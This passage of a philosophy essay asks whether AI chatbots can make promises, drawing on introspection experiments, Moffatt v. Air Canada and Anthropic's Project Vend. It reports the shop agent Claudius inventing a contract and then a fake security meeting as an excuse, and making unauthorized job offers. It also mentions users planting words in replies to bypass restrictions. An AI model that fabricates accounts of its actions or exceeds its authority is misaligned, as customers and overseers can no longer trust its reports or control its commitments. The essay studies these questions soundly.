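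The contents of the record also matter, because disputing a promise requires knowing how it came about. If K.C. has only the card, he can comply or apologise, but he cannot object that he promised only because Ben claimed to need the book for an exam. The ledger in the office chat recorded who was owed what, the current status and who had changed it, with room for a note. Bei and colleagues' system kept references to the original messages, which would give an agent more evidence for disputing a promise.

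The comparison with K.C. is limited because he was an adult when he had his accident and had already spent years learning what it is to give one's word and to let people down. He was also conscious, so his case cannot show that a being without experience could own anything. But it does remove one objection to machine commitment, that a system which forgets each conversation cannot be bound by what it said there. The office chat provides little evidence about whether a model has the rest of what K.C. kept, because each episode ends two steps after the agenda is final. If the assistant has booked the room that Alice cancelled, she never finds out, and nobody asks it to explain.

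## Experiments on whether models can tell what they meant to say

In the office chat, the experimenters wrote the assistant's promise to book the Maple room, so no model had chosen to make it. If someone slipped a promise into Anna's letter to Ben, she would probably notice and tell him she never meant to say it. Keshet denies that a language model can attribute words to itself or disown them as Anna could. Experimenters have begun to test a similar ability by putting words into a model's reply and asking whether it meant them.

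### Planting a word, then planting the thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, could tell what they had meant to say. A user shows the model an ordinary sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asks what word it brings to mind. The experimenter writes a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

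A model could give this answer just by reading the conversation, since "bread" has nothing to do with the painting. To test whether anything else affects the answer, Lindsey altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token and can look up again later. He recorded the activations that follow a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for a hundred other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then added this pattern to the activations at the tokens of the painting sentence, which come before the inserted word, without changing the text. He calls this concept injection. After this, Claude Opus 4.1 more often answered that it had meant "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

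He repeated the test with fifty pairs of sentences and words. As one control, he injected the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that interference alone did not produce the change. As another, he injected the pattern for "bread" only at the later question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", and this had no similar effect. So the pattern had to be present before the word, not just when the model answered the question.

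The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many other models showed a smaller one. The smaller effects are weak evidence, because each model's score is its largest change across many layers and five injection strengths, and the largest of many noisy results will usually look like an effect even when there is none. The scoring also counted a reply as claiming the word if the model claimed it and then backed away, as Opus 4.1 did in one case after giving a bizarre explanation.

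The experiment bears on self-attribution because the model's answer depends on an earlier internal state, not only on the visible text. Normally an outsider could not tell whether an answer depended on the state or only on the text, because the text up to a given token fixes the model's activations there. Concept injection changes the state while keeping the text the same, and the answer changes with the state. Anna's flatmate could not detect such a change by reading a transcript of Monday's conversation, because the transcript contains only the text.

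### A check with nobody behind it

Lindsey suggests that, in the simplest mechanism that could explain the result, part of the network compares the word in the reply with what the earlier activations made likely, and the model disowns the word if the two do not match. Such a check could be useful to a chatbot, since users sometimes put words into its replies to bypass its restrictions.

The check evidently does not show what caused the word. The experimenter inserted "bread", and the planted pattern did not help produce it. On Searle's account, an intention is carried out only if it causes the action, so the model's claim that it meant to say "bread" would be false even if the pattern were an intention. Anna would make the same mistake if she found the book gone from her shelf and, because she had been planning to return it, concluded that she had.

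It is also unclear whether the pattern works as an intention. It might change how the model interprets the sentence about the painting, so that "bread" seems a suitable response. The model would then be judging whether the word fits the sentence rather than remembering what it was about to say. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a model could copy the words correctly and still associate them with bread.

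A critic could accept the result but say that this is a consistency check with no subject behind it. A shop till can compare the cash in its drawer with the day's sales and report a mismatch, without having meant to sell anything. But people may monitor themselves by comparison too. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) mentions a proposal that human intentions work by simulating the feedback an action will bring, so that a person can notice when the result differs. If that is right, finding such a check in a model does not show whether there is a subject behind it, because people and tills both have one.

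Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no result of this kind could show that a system undertakes commitments. Drawing on Brandom, he says that undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction what one does, and that no fact about a system's internal workings puts it in that position. He leaves open whether future institutions could. If he is right, these experiments cannot count against machine commitment either. They could still matter to anyone deciding whether to give a system such a position, because a system that cannot tell its own words from forgeries cannot dispute a forged promise.

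### Noticing that something is odd

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the user tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" and asks whether it detects one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When the user asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of fifty replies suggested that it had recognised the injection. Lindsey says that failure is still the norm.

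Other researchers have repeated this result on open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in Qwen-32B. The experimenters injected the concept only while the model was processing the first turn of the conversation, so the model later had to detect it from stored activations. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), another team trained a similar Qwen model to detect injections and reached 95.5% with no false alarms. But the paper notes that such training may install a mechanism specific to the task rather than reveal a general ability.

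The main dispute is about what the models detect. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models can notice that something is wrong but often cannot identify the concept involved and guess a common word instead. *Can LLMs Introspect?* grants that models detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely respond to an irregularity and then report it, as a person might say "something's off" when a lift shudders without reporting on her own mind. On the other side, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites the argument that a pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of *having been injected*, so the pattern cannot simply push the model into saying that an injection occurred.

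Lederman and Mahowald's criticism applies less easily to the experiment with the inserted word. The content matters in that experiment, because the model accepts "bread" when the planted concept is bread. The other criticism still applies, because an unexpected "bread" is an irregularity and planting the concept beforehand removes that irregularity.

### The same question for an open model

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether Meta's Llama-3.1-70B could report a prefill, which is text that someone else has written at the beginning of its answer. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting, and then asked whether someone had written the beginning of its answer. When they started the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually said that someone had. In the five subject areas where it reliably detected short prefills, it gave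 this response a probability between 56% and 99%.

They then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. Conversely, when Llama had picked a food freely, swapping in the request for haggis could make it wrongly report a prefill. They produced this error in all eight areas they tried.

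G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped activations as the model's stored intent, but those activations also carry the user's request. A waiter convinced that a customer had ordered haggis would not find it odd that he had brought it, whatever he had planned to bring. The experiment confirms in an open model that the verdict depends on stored states, but it does not separate what the model was going to say from its representation of the user's request.

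In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) edited only the text, not the activations. They found questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text in its voice that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its words, Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never denied writing text that it had written. With the most effective way of asking, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

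Disowning the text and departing from it often came apart. The table shows the two kinds of mixed result for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Where the inserted text was | Disowned the text but followed it | Accepted the text but returned to its usual preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn in the conversation | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |

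Whether a model disowned the text depended mainly on the text's style, while whether it returned to its usual answer depended mainly on the preference the text expressed. In some longer tests, Claude Opus 4.5 also used hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. Style is a good clue to authorship, and Anna recognised her note by her handwriting. But a model that relies on style is using the visible text, as any careful reader could, rather than remembering what it intended. These results also make it harder to interpret studies that used promises or announcements written for the models, since some models may have treated those words as somebody else's.

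### Preparing a sentence and planning a week

A model can compare its words with an earlier intention only if it prepares something before it writes, and there is evidence that models do. G. and Lindsey cite a 2025 case study from Anthropic in which Claude chose the last word of a line of verse before generating the words leading up to it. They also describe earlier work in which researchers could read features such as the length of an answer from a model's internal states before its first token. In their own test, they ran each open-ended request, such as "Think of a food", fifty times. The assistant version of Llama chose the same topic far more often than the version that had been through only the first stage of training.

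The planned rhyme works a little like an intention in Bratman's sense, because it constrains the words that lead up to it. But it is a plan for a line of verse, and the model has carried it out when the line ends. Suppose a chatbot tells Ben, "I'll remind you about the book on Friday," and had prepared the word "Friday" before it wrote "I'll". This would show that it meant to *say* "Friday", but Anna meant to say it too when she lied. One would have to look at what the chatbot does about the reminder to find out whether it has a plan for Friday itself.

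Models also differ from people in how they settle on one of several equally good options. Anna can pick Friday over Thursday in her head and tell Ben later. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examined games in which a model is supposed to hold a secret choice. The model had no choice to retrieve unless something had already established one. When its context contained a choice, such as "index 8", it gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. When the experimenters sampled a choice and added it to the conversation, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases.

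One would expect this from the way the models work, since the request fixes the activations before the first token and runs can differ only through the random draw of tokens. Llama's preference for one food is therefore a leaning that the request produces on every run. A model evenly balanced between Thursday and Friday decides by writing one of them down, in its reply or in its reasoning. A person with a diary sometimes decides in the same way, and the decision can still guide what she does. But the model's plan lasts until Friday only if the text is kept.

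### People who defend choices they did not make

People also make mistakes about what they meant to do. Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when every later sign of noticing was counted. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

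Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, even though the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

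Claude similarly invented its explanation of "bread". The models in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* gave explanations that fit whichever choice sampling had produced. When the experimenters had supplied a reason with the choice, the models reported that reason. A model's explanation after the fact is therefore poor evidence of why it chose, unless the model had the reason beforehand.

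The original study may exaggerate how little people notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues swapped photographs on a computer screen eight times for each of 41 participants. The participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly picked out 84% when the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs. Their pupils also widened after swaps they had not mentioned. Ten people never said anything during the test, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. The swaps were probably easier to notice in this version, because it had no card trick and gave participants five seconds to look at the picture. But in a second experiment, with faces, people also noticed swaps without reporting them.

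The same caution applies to models, because Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference while accepting the inserted text as its own. Its answer to the direct question therefore did not reflect everything that affected its behaviour. Swapping a model's choice is harder, however. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a test of fifteen models in which the user calmly tells the model that it chose the response it had rejected. The model's actual choice remains in its context, so it could catch the error by rereading the conversation, and the test is weak evidence about its access to an earlier intention.

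People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. So people also rely on cues that can mislead them when they judge whether an outcome is theirs.

Nobody concludes from these errors that the participants had no standpoint, so a model's false claim that it meant to say "bread" cannot show that the model has none. But people in these studies could also remember a choice, notice that someone was attributing a different one to them, and object. One of Grassi and colleagues' participants told the experimenter, "I'm pretty sure I selected the other image," and added that they had doubted earlier pictures too. For promises, this ability matters more than never being fooled.

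### Which standpoint the results bear on

The experiments give some support to the idea that models have a part of self-locating thought. A model can sometimes tell words that fit its earlier states from those that don't, and say which are its own. But suppose software gives Monday's conversation to a second copy of the same model. The copy computes the same activations from the same text, so its check gives the same result, although it did not write the reply. The check can identify what a model of this kind would have said, but not which copy said it. Anna's handwriting is a better check because nobody else has it. Whether this matters for a promise depends on whether the promise would bind the copy, the model or the character. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie their internal states to the character in particular.

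The evidence on whether models acknowledge their own work is mixed. Wang and colleagues gave models records of programming tasks and asked whether they had written the assistant's part. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Google's Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the successful attempts than the failed ones, but taking responsibility for one's promises requires acknowledging the broken ones too.

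However, attributing something to itself can change what a model does. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it saw the answer as its own. The tendency disappeared when the experimenters said the answer came from another model, with the model changing its mind in 33.2% of cases when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it could not. The paper calls this attachment irrational, which is fair for factual questions, but having made a promise is a reason to keep it. The experiment relied on a label in the text, though, and a false label might have worked just as well.

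None of these results shows that a model has a felt point of view. Claude sometimes described an injected concept as "overly intense", but Lindsey could verify only that it had detected and named the concept, and he suspects that the prompt encouraged such descriptions. He says that the results do not directly address whether the model has any subjective experience. Some theories hold that a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Lindsey did not demonstrate such a representation directly, and even on these theories it might not be enough for consciousness. Other theories tie consciousness to living bodies, which would make the experiment irrelevant. Baker claims that no observable conditions could suffice for a first-person perspective, but even someone who rejects that claim would need a theory of consciousness to get from these results to experience.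 The planted pattern affects the comparison, which leads the model to say "I meant to say that", and this explanation would be the same whether or not the model felt anything.

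## Deployed chatbots and the question of who is bound

When a company offers a chatbot to the public, people act on what it writes. Some lose money when it is wrong and want to know who has to put things right. In one well-documented case, an airline's chatbot told a customer about a refund the airline did not offer. In another, a language model running a small shop said it would deliver goods in person.

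### A refund the airline did not offer

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver at the airline's reduced bereavement fare. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The same reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week. Months later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim.

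In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, summarized this argument as in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

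The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. A customer misled by a printed sign could make the same case. Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. He did not know what kind of chatbot it was, because the airline did not tell him. Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it may not have been a language model.

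The chatbot had not exactly promised anything either; it had wrongly described a procedure. Even so, Moffatt ended up with the same money as if the chatbot's words had bound the airline. The two tickets cost 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have cost 979.48 at the bereavement fare. Rivers treated the lower fare as what the flights were worth and awarded the difference, 650.88 dollars, plus interest and fees.

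Sookman (2024) describes the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a small step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court. The airline also argued its case badly by relying on contract terms without producing them, so another company with clear terms might do better.

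The case shows that the law can hold a company liable for what its chatbot says without finding that the chatbot committed itself to anything. Nobody asked the tribunal to decide whether a chatbot can make commitments, and the company's liability does not imply that it cannot. A company can also be liable for what a clerk tells a customer, even though clerks can make promises.

### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

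The second case involves a system that did write about itself and what it was going to do. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report, describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The shopkeeper, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

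On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. VentureBeat's *Can AI run a physical shop?* reproduces a screenshot in which Claudius says that it is already waiting at the machine.

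An undertaking like this can't be carried out, however many tools the developers add. The empty promises that Tang and colleagues describe mostly concern what a system is able to do, whereas Claudius was wrong about what it was. Its instructions described it as a digital agent and stated that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it. They also called it the owner of the machine and gave it a "home office", which would suit a human shopkeeper better. That may have contributed to the mistake, but Anthropic does not know what triggered it.

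The Claudius episode shows that a system can write "I will" confidently and in detail without knowing even roughly what "I" refers to. It would be hasty to conclude that Claudius had no standpoint, since a man with a delusion who promises to fly to Ben's window with the book still has thoughts about himself, though some of them are badly wrong.

When employees told Claudius that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry goods, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

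Giving an excuse like this is part of how people answer for a promise. Anna gave a similar one when she said she had promised only because Ben had told her about an exam. But Anna could be right about the exam, while Claudius had made up the basis for its excuse and then recorded it in the notes it used as memory. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius told the waiting customers that it would not be coming or asked Andon Labs to deliver the goods instead, which is what someone who had taken ownership of the promise would have done first.

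Claudius also failed to stick to plans it could have carried out. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius praised the question and eventually announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

### What changed in the later shops

Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, its AI shopkeeper, became better at keeping its word, mainly because it was more careful about what it promised. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had tools for tracking orders and setting itself reminders. The developers also told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to the checklists an organisation uses to remember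 its past mistakes.

Claudius still made unauthorized offers. When someone reported shoplifting, it began negotiating to hire him as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When told that it had no authority to hire anybody, it answered that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway.

The chief executive was another agent, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Cash was ready to fix a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. The shop would have paid the difference if the price rose and collected it if the price fell. When a staff member mentioned a 1958 American law that bans onion futures, Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

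That looks like withdrawing an undertaking for a good reason, which is part of ownership. But staff could also persuade these agents of false claims. One of them convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted to call its chief executive "Big Dawg". An agent that accepts good and bad objections equally readily may just be deferring to whoever spoke last. To find out, someone would have to cite both a real law and an invented one to the agent and see whether it checked.

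In 2026 Andon Labs opened its own shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a job interview in which an applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off. Luna correctly replied that it was an AI and had no face, though it had not always told applicants this.

Luna hired two people, but SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company also signed the shop's three-year lease, at $7,500 a month. Luna can cancel a shift, but people at the company sort out the worker's pay. So Andon Labs gave the agent a good deal of control over the shop but remained responsible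 for the wages and rent.

### A reminder promised on Monday

Claudius ran on at least three models and kept its name throughout. If it had promised a customer something under the first model, it is not obvious whether the same party would still have owed it under the third. Suppose a chatbot tells Ben on Monday, "I'll remind you about the book on Friday," then saves a note and sets a timer. On Wednesday the company replaces the model with a newer one. On Friday the timer goes off, and the new model reads the note and reminds Ben. Several things might have made the promise.

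| Candidate | What it is | Its position on Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The trained weights, meaning the numbers that training fixed | Out of service |
| Hardware | The machines that computed Monday's reply | Busy with other conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model running one conversation, on whatever hardware | Ended on Wednesday |
| Thread | A chain of instances, each taking over the conversation from the last | Continues if the new model receives Monday's conversation |
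| Character | The assistant, with its name and manner | Continues if the new model plays it |
| Deployed system | Model, notes, timer and other tools together | Running, with one part replaced |
| Company | The business that provides the product | Unchanged |

The weights are a poor candidate even without the replacement. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model does not learn from its users in real time, so nothing in the weights records that Ben is owed a reminder. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the philosopher David Chalmers also argues that a model is an abstract object and behaves so differently in different conversations that no single description fits it. He objects to the hardware because a company may compute one answer in New York and the next in Texas.

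Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread. He leaves open whether language models really have beliefs and desires. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he admits that such states are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. We could extend the idea and say that a thread quasi-intends to remind Ben. This would help us decide which thing is the best candidate for having promised, but not whether anything has promised.

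A thread continues through Wednesday's change of model if the new model receives the whole of Monday's conversation. Chalmers defines one instance as the successor of another when it receives the other's conversational history as its own context. But in Ben's case the new model receives only a note, so strictly Friday's instance belongs to a new thread, and the thread that made the promise stopped on Monday. Chalmers could relax the definition, because he describes succession as roughly a relation of memory and a note is a kind of memory. He would then have to say how much a note must contain. A thread can also split if the company sends Monday's conversation to two instances, since both would be successors. Ben might then get two reminders, which is harmless, but it would be a problem if two people each had a claim to be paid by a different branch.

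The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that none of these candidates lasts from one step of a conversation to the next. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps, and that this is not enough to make up a persisting subject. If he is right, whatever wrote "I'll remind you" no longer existed by the time Ben could reply.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over than the transcript, because the stored activations hold the model's interpretation of the text so far. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight channels for retrieving these activations, so the prediction at token 101 draws on 100 earlier positions through 64,000 separate connections. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread, even when a company changes models mid-conversation.

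Their reply is convincing for a conversation that stays with one model. It doesn't cover Ben's case, because the new model cannot use the old one's activations and has to compute its own from whatever text it gets. Birch's description is about right when the company replaces the model. The virtual instance that made the promise no longer exists on Friday, and something else sends the reminder, just as Anna's flatmate, rather than Anna, returned the book.

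But a debt can outlast the debtor. If Anna dies on Wednesday, her family will probably feel that Ben should have his book back, and the law has rules for paying what the dead owed. A later instance could similarly take over an earlier one's promise without being the same subject. Chalmers's own comparison with the television series *Severance*, in which some employees have separate selves at work and at home, raises this possibility. He is inclined to think that psychological connections, such as memory, make someone the same person over time. Even if he is right about who survives, K.C. could owe Ben a book that he did not remember borrowing. For promises, it matters more that somebody takes on the debt and that Ben can find out who.

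### The part and the player

The character seems to solve the problem, because the new model can go on playing it, but its status is disputed. Beckmann and Butlin describe an early account by Murray Shanahan and others on which a language model can role-play a great many characters. One could take this to mean that there is no individual, only a model quite unlike a person and the short-lived parts it plays. A promise would then be a line in a play, and an actor who promises to marry Juliet while playing Romeo is still free to marry somebody else.

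The comparison fails in one important respect, because Romeo's promise has no consequences outside the theatre, while Ben's reminder arrives in his real inbox and he may be relying on it instead of writing the date in his diary. Shanahan's view also seems to have become less simple. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2025 work in which he suggests that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts. That would fit Monday's conversation, in which "I'm happy to help" seems to be about the character and "I've set a timer" about the system that set it.

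Other researchers now treat the assistant character as more than one role among many, because training makes it the default. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a character realised in a model, or in one conversation with it, is a serious candidate for having a mind. Part of their evidence is that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations.

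A character can also change without new training. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to play various roles. In one published example, it said it was a language model but also an engineer. When the researchers altered its activations to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. These are selected examples, and nobody has tested whether something similar happened to Claudius.

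This makes the character alone a poor candidate for the party bound by a promise. Congdon points out that a single instruction can reverse a chatbot's apparent beliefs, or make it behave like a computer program that outputs only code. If Ben asked the assistant on Thursday to talk like a pirate, nobody would think its promise had lapsed because its manner had changed. And if promises did belong to the character, the goods that Claudius promised on 1 April, while presenting itself as a man in a blazer, would have been owed by that fictional man. The shopkeeper character that later returned to work could have correctly denied ever promising them.

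The deployed system is a better candidate for being bound by the promise. It can keep a record of the promise, act on it when the time comes, and withdraw it if Ben releases the system from it. The system continues when its model is replaced, as a publisher does when its staff changes. On Friday the new model has to treat the note as a record of what *it* owes, rather than what some other assistant owes, but K.C. had to do the same with his card. Whether the system owns the promise depends on what it does when Ben complains.

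The system's weakness is that somebody else decides where it begins and ends. If the engineers lose the notes on Wednesday, Ben can paste Monday's conversation into the chat and ask why he got no reminder. The new model may write a good apology, but it would probably do that even if he had made the conversation up. If the engineers copy the notes into two products, two systems may be bound by the same promise. An administrator who reorganizes files cannot erase Anna's promises or bind a second person to them. The company can prevent such accidents, but the system usually can't.

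So Ben may do best to look to the company, which exists throughout the week and has money and a complaints department. But nobody there knew about Ben's book, and the company may have committed only to supplying a product that works reasonably well.

### Promises that nobody seems to have made

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that cases like Ben's leave a responsibility gap, a situation in which people would normally hold somebody responsible but nobody is an appropriate target. In a standard example by Andreas Matthias, a lift that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned.

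Löhr thinks the gap is clearer with speech. Strangers as well as the victim may blame a driver who knocks someone down, whereas a broken promise wrongs the person to whom it was made. He imagines a later version of Amazon's Alexa that learns from its owner. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, but fails to. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the device is still learning. The owner has a complaint about a broken promise, but Amazon did not make the promise, and Alexa does not seem to be the kind of thing that could owe anyone anything.

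The usual reply is that there is no gap, because people are responsible for what the machine says. Philip Nickel, whom Löhr quotes, calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise and assigns ultimate responsibility to persons or companies, or to nobody. Green and Michel's proxy account is a version of this reply. Fenoglio agrees that accountability stays with human beings and adds that more capable models would not change this. Löhr accepts the reply for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he thinks the reply fails for some other things a chatbot writes, such as a wrong remark about the weather.

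*Moffatt* suggests that companies can fill more of the gap than Löhr allows. Air Canada was liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, even if it could not have foreseen the particular sentence the chatbot would produce. A company that sells a learning assistant could have a similar duty, and "it is still learning" would then be an admission that customers should not yet rely on it. Nor could the company just tell customers to check for themselves. Air Canada argued this, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

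But *Moffatt* fills the gap only where somebody has lost money. If Ben gets no reminder and merely feels foolish when Anna turns up with the book, he has no damages to claim, though a friend who had promised to remind him would still owe him an apology. Löhr is right that rules about negligence and defective products don't cover this obligation, although a company could accept it by announcing that it will treat its chatbot's promises as its own. Löhr would answer that new rules of this kind confirm there was a gap to fill.

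He concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility so that it applies to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they do not really speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend something close to the second option. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. This view is hard to reconcile with *Moffatt*, at least as a guide to what customers may rely on, since Moffatt had no trouble understanding the chatbot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that readers supply the meaning, as they do when they read a thermometer.

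Löhr's preferred option does not follow from the gap. If a parrot learns to say "I'll feed the cat" and the cat goes hungry, the parrot hasn't made a promise just because nobody else did. People may want somebody to hold responsible when there is nobody, which is a reason to arrange for someone to take on the responsibility. It is a reason to choose the chatbot only if the chatbot can act on that responsibility, for example by admitting to Ben on Saturday that it forgot and remembering the next time he asks.
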